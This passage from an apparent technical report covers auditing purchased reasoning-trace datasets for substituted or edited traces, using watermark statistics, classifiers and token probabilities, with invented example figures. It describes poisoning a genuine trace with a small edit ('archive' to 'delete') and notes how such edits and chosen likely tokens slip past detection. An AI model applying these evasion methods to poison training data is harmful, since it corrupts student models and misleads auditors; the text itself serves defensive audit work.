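An example with invented figures shows how much an origin test can contribute. A buyer pays for 50,000 traces from a marked model, but somebody has replaced 500 of them (1%) with unmarked text. Genuine traces score an average of six standard deviations above chance on the test.

The pooled score for the corpus is

$$\frac{6 \times 49{,}500}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 1{,}328$$

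compared with 1,342 for an intact corpus, so the corpus passes easily. It would pass even if the proportions were reversed, since 500 genuine traces among 49,500 fakes would still score about 13. A pooled test is therefore almost useless for finding a small substitution. Mixing is also a known way to evade audits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest operators of paid model services may randomly mix genuine and substituted outputs to hide the signal.

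The auditor therefore tests each trace separately, with a threshold that 98% of genuine traces and 0.1% of unmarked ones pass:

| | Pass | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine traces | 48,510 | 990 |
| Replacements | 0 or 1 | About 500 |
| Total | About 48,510 | About 1,490 |

Only a third of the flagged traces are replacements. The others are genuine traces that were too short or too predictable to carry a clear mark. The auditor can't accuse the seller over any one of them, but the total is informative. An intact corpus would produce about 1,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 31, so 1,490 is far too many to be luck. If $F$ is the number of flags and $N$ the number of traces, the estimated number of replacements is

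$$R = \frac{F - 0.02N}{0.999 - 0.02} = \frac{1{,}490 - 1{,}000}{0.979} \approx 500$$

This estimate depends on the 98% pass rate being accurate for this corpus. If genuine traces passed only 97% of the time, an intact corpus would produce 1,500 flags, and the auditor would infer 500 replacements that didn't exist. The auditor should therefore measure the pass rate on fresh marked traces for similar problems. A sample of 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 97% from 98%.

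Length helps sort the flagged traces. Suppose 99.99% of genuine traces longer than 6,000 tokens pass the test, and 1% of the long traces are replacements. A long trace that fails then has about a 99% chance of being a replacement.

The buyer should have the teacher solve the 1,490 flagged problems again, which costs about 3% as much as generating the whole corpus. This is better than deleting the flagged traces, which would remove nearly every replacement but also 990 genuine traces. Deletion would also remove short and predictable solutions more often than others, and that selection can itself change what a student learns. The buyer should also ask the seller for an explanation and have someone read the flagged traces. If the replacements only fill in for answers that the teacher cut off, the problem is a wrong label, but if they share an odd pattern, it may be poisoning.

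This audit can't detect poison that the marked model wrote itself, so the content of the 48,510 traces that passed still needs to be checked, and the student's behaviour needs to be tested.

### A short edit inside a genuine trace

Someone can also poison a genuine trace by changing a few words, such as replacing "archive the file" with "delete the file" in an agent's plan. A watermark test is very unlikely to detect such a small edit.

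Suppose an attacker rewrites a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token trace, and each score depends on the four preceding tokens. The edit spoils at most 16 scores. At an entropy of 0.2 nats per token, the Gumbel-max formula puts the whole trace about 7.07 standard deviations above chance before the edit and 7.03 after it. Testing only the edited passage doesn't help, because 16 marked tokens would score about 2 points more than 16 unmarked ones, while chance alone varies the score by about 4. TextSeal's localised search is also poorly suited to this, because it looks for marked passages of at least 64 tokens, not small gaps in them.

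If the seller provides the signed originals and the program used to reformat them, the auditor can separate changes made by reformatting from other changes. The auditor checks the signatures on the originals, runs the program on them and compares the results with the traces for sale. Any remaining difference is one the seller has not explained. In a corpus of 50,000 traces, this might leave 30 to read by hand, instead of the tens of thousands that reformatting had changed.

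### When the teacher leaves no mark

With an unmarked teacher such as R1, the auditor can rely only on fingerprints and any existing records. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 of 50,000 "R1" traces have been replaced with another model's, and that a style classifier correctly identifies 95% of traces from either source. It flags 2,475 genuine traces and 475 replacements, and misses the other 25 replacements. Only 16% of the flagged traces are replacements, about half the share in the watermark audit.

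The number of flags is also harder to interpret. An intact corpus would produce 2,500 flags and the altered one produces 2,950, but the intact corpus would produce 3,000 if the true error rate on these problems were 6% instead of 5%. The 95% also assumes that the auditor trained the classifier on text from the substitute model, and a dishonest seller has no reason to name that model.

Comparing the corpus with fresh R1 traces avoids that assumption but works poorly for small substitutions. Replacing 1% of the traces changes any average by only a hundredth as much as replacing them all, so the test needs roughly 10,000 times as many traces. If 50 pairs were enough to detect a complete substitution, detecting a 1% substitution would take about 500,000.

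An auditor with an open-weight teacher can look for a short edit by checking the probability the teacher gives each token. The sentence averages that Liu and colleagues use to trace a student's habits are too coarse for this. If 19 tokens in a sentence each have a probability of 95% and an altered digit has 0.01%, the geometric mean is still 60%, which is unremarkable for a sentence with a few free choices. The auditor should look at the least likely tokens. Genuine traces may also contain some unlikely tokens, unless the generator used a setting that excludes them. With such a setting, a token outside the permitted set suggests that someone changed the text or misreported the settings. An attacker can avoid this check by choosing a wrong step whose tokens are all reasonably likely under the teacher.

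Records made during generation are better evidence of small changes, where they exist.

### What published audits have checked

No published audit appears to have tested the teacher labels of public reasoning datasets or searched the datasets for altered traces, so we don't know how often labels are wrong or traces have been altered.

The closest large study of datasets is *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used language models to read the papers, project pages and blogs documenting 83 popular training datasets and trace the datasets' sources, which produced a map of 430 datasets. They found hidden overlaps. For example, Fast-Math-R1-SFT combined OpenR1-Math-220k with a larger collection that already included it, and Caco-1.3M had inherited 38% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, from its sources. A buyer can use such a map to see where to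 look for originals, but it relies mainly on what each dataset's makers wrote, so it would reproduce a false teacher label.

The audit of resold model access by Zhang and colleagues tested labels on live services, not on datasets. It also gives buyers a reason to check more than one sample, because the resellers don't document where they send requests. A service that passes one check may use a different model later, so a corpus collected over several months could come from more than one model.

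Other audits examine the quality of reasoning but not its origin. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used language models to judge the factual reliability of individual steps in distilled medical reasoning, and two clinical experts checked 450 of the steps. The best documented case of mislabelled reasoning traces is still the "Opus" corpus that barozp investigated.
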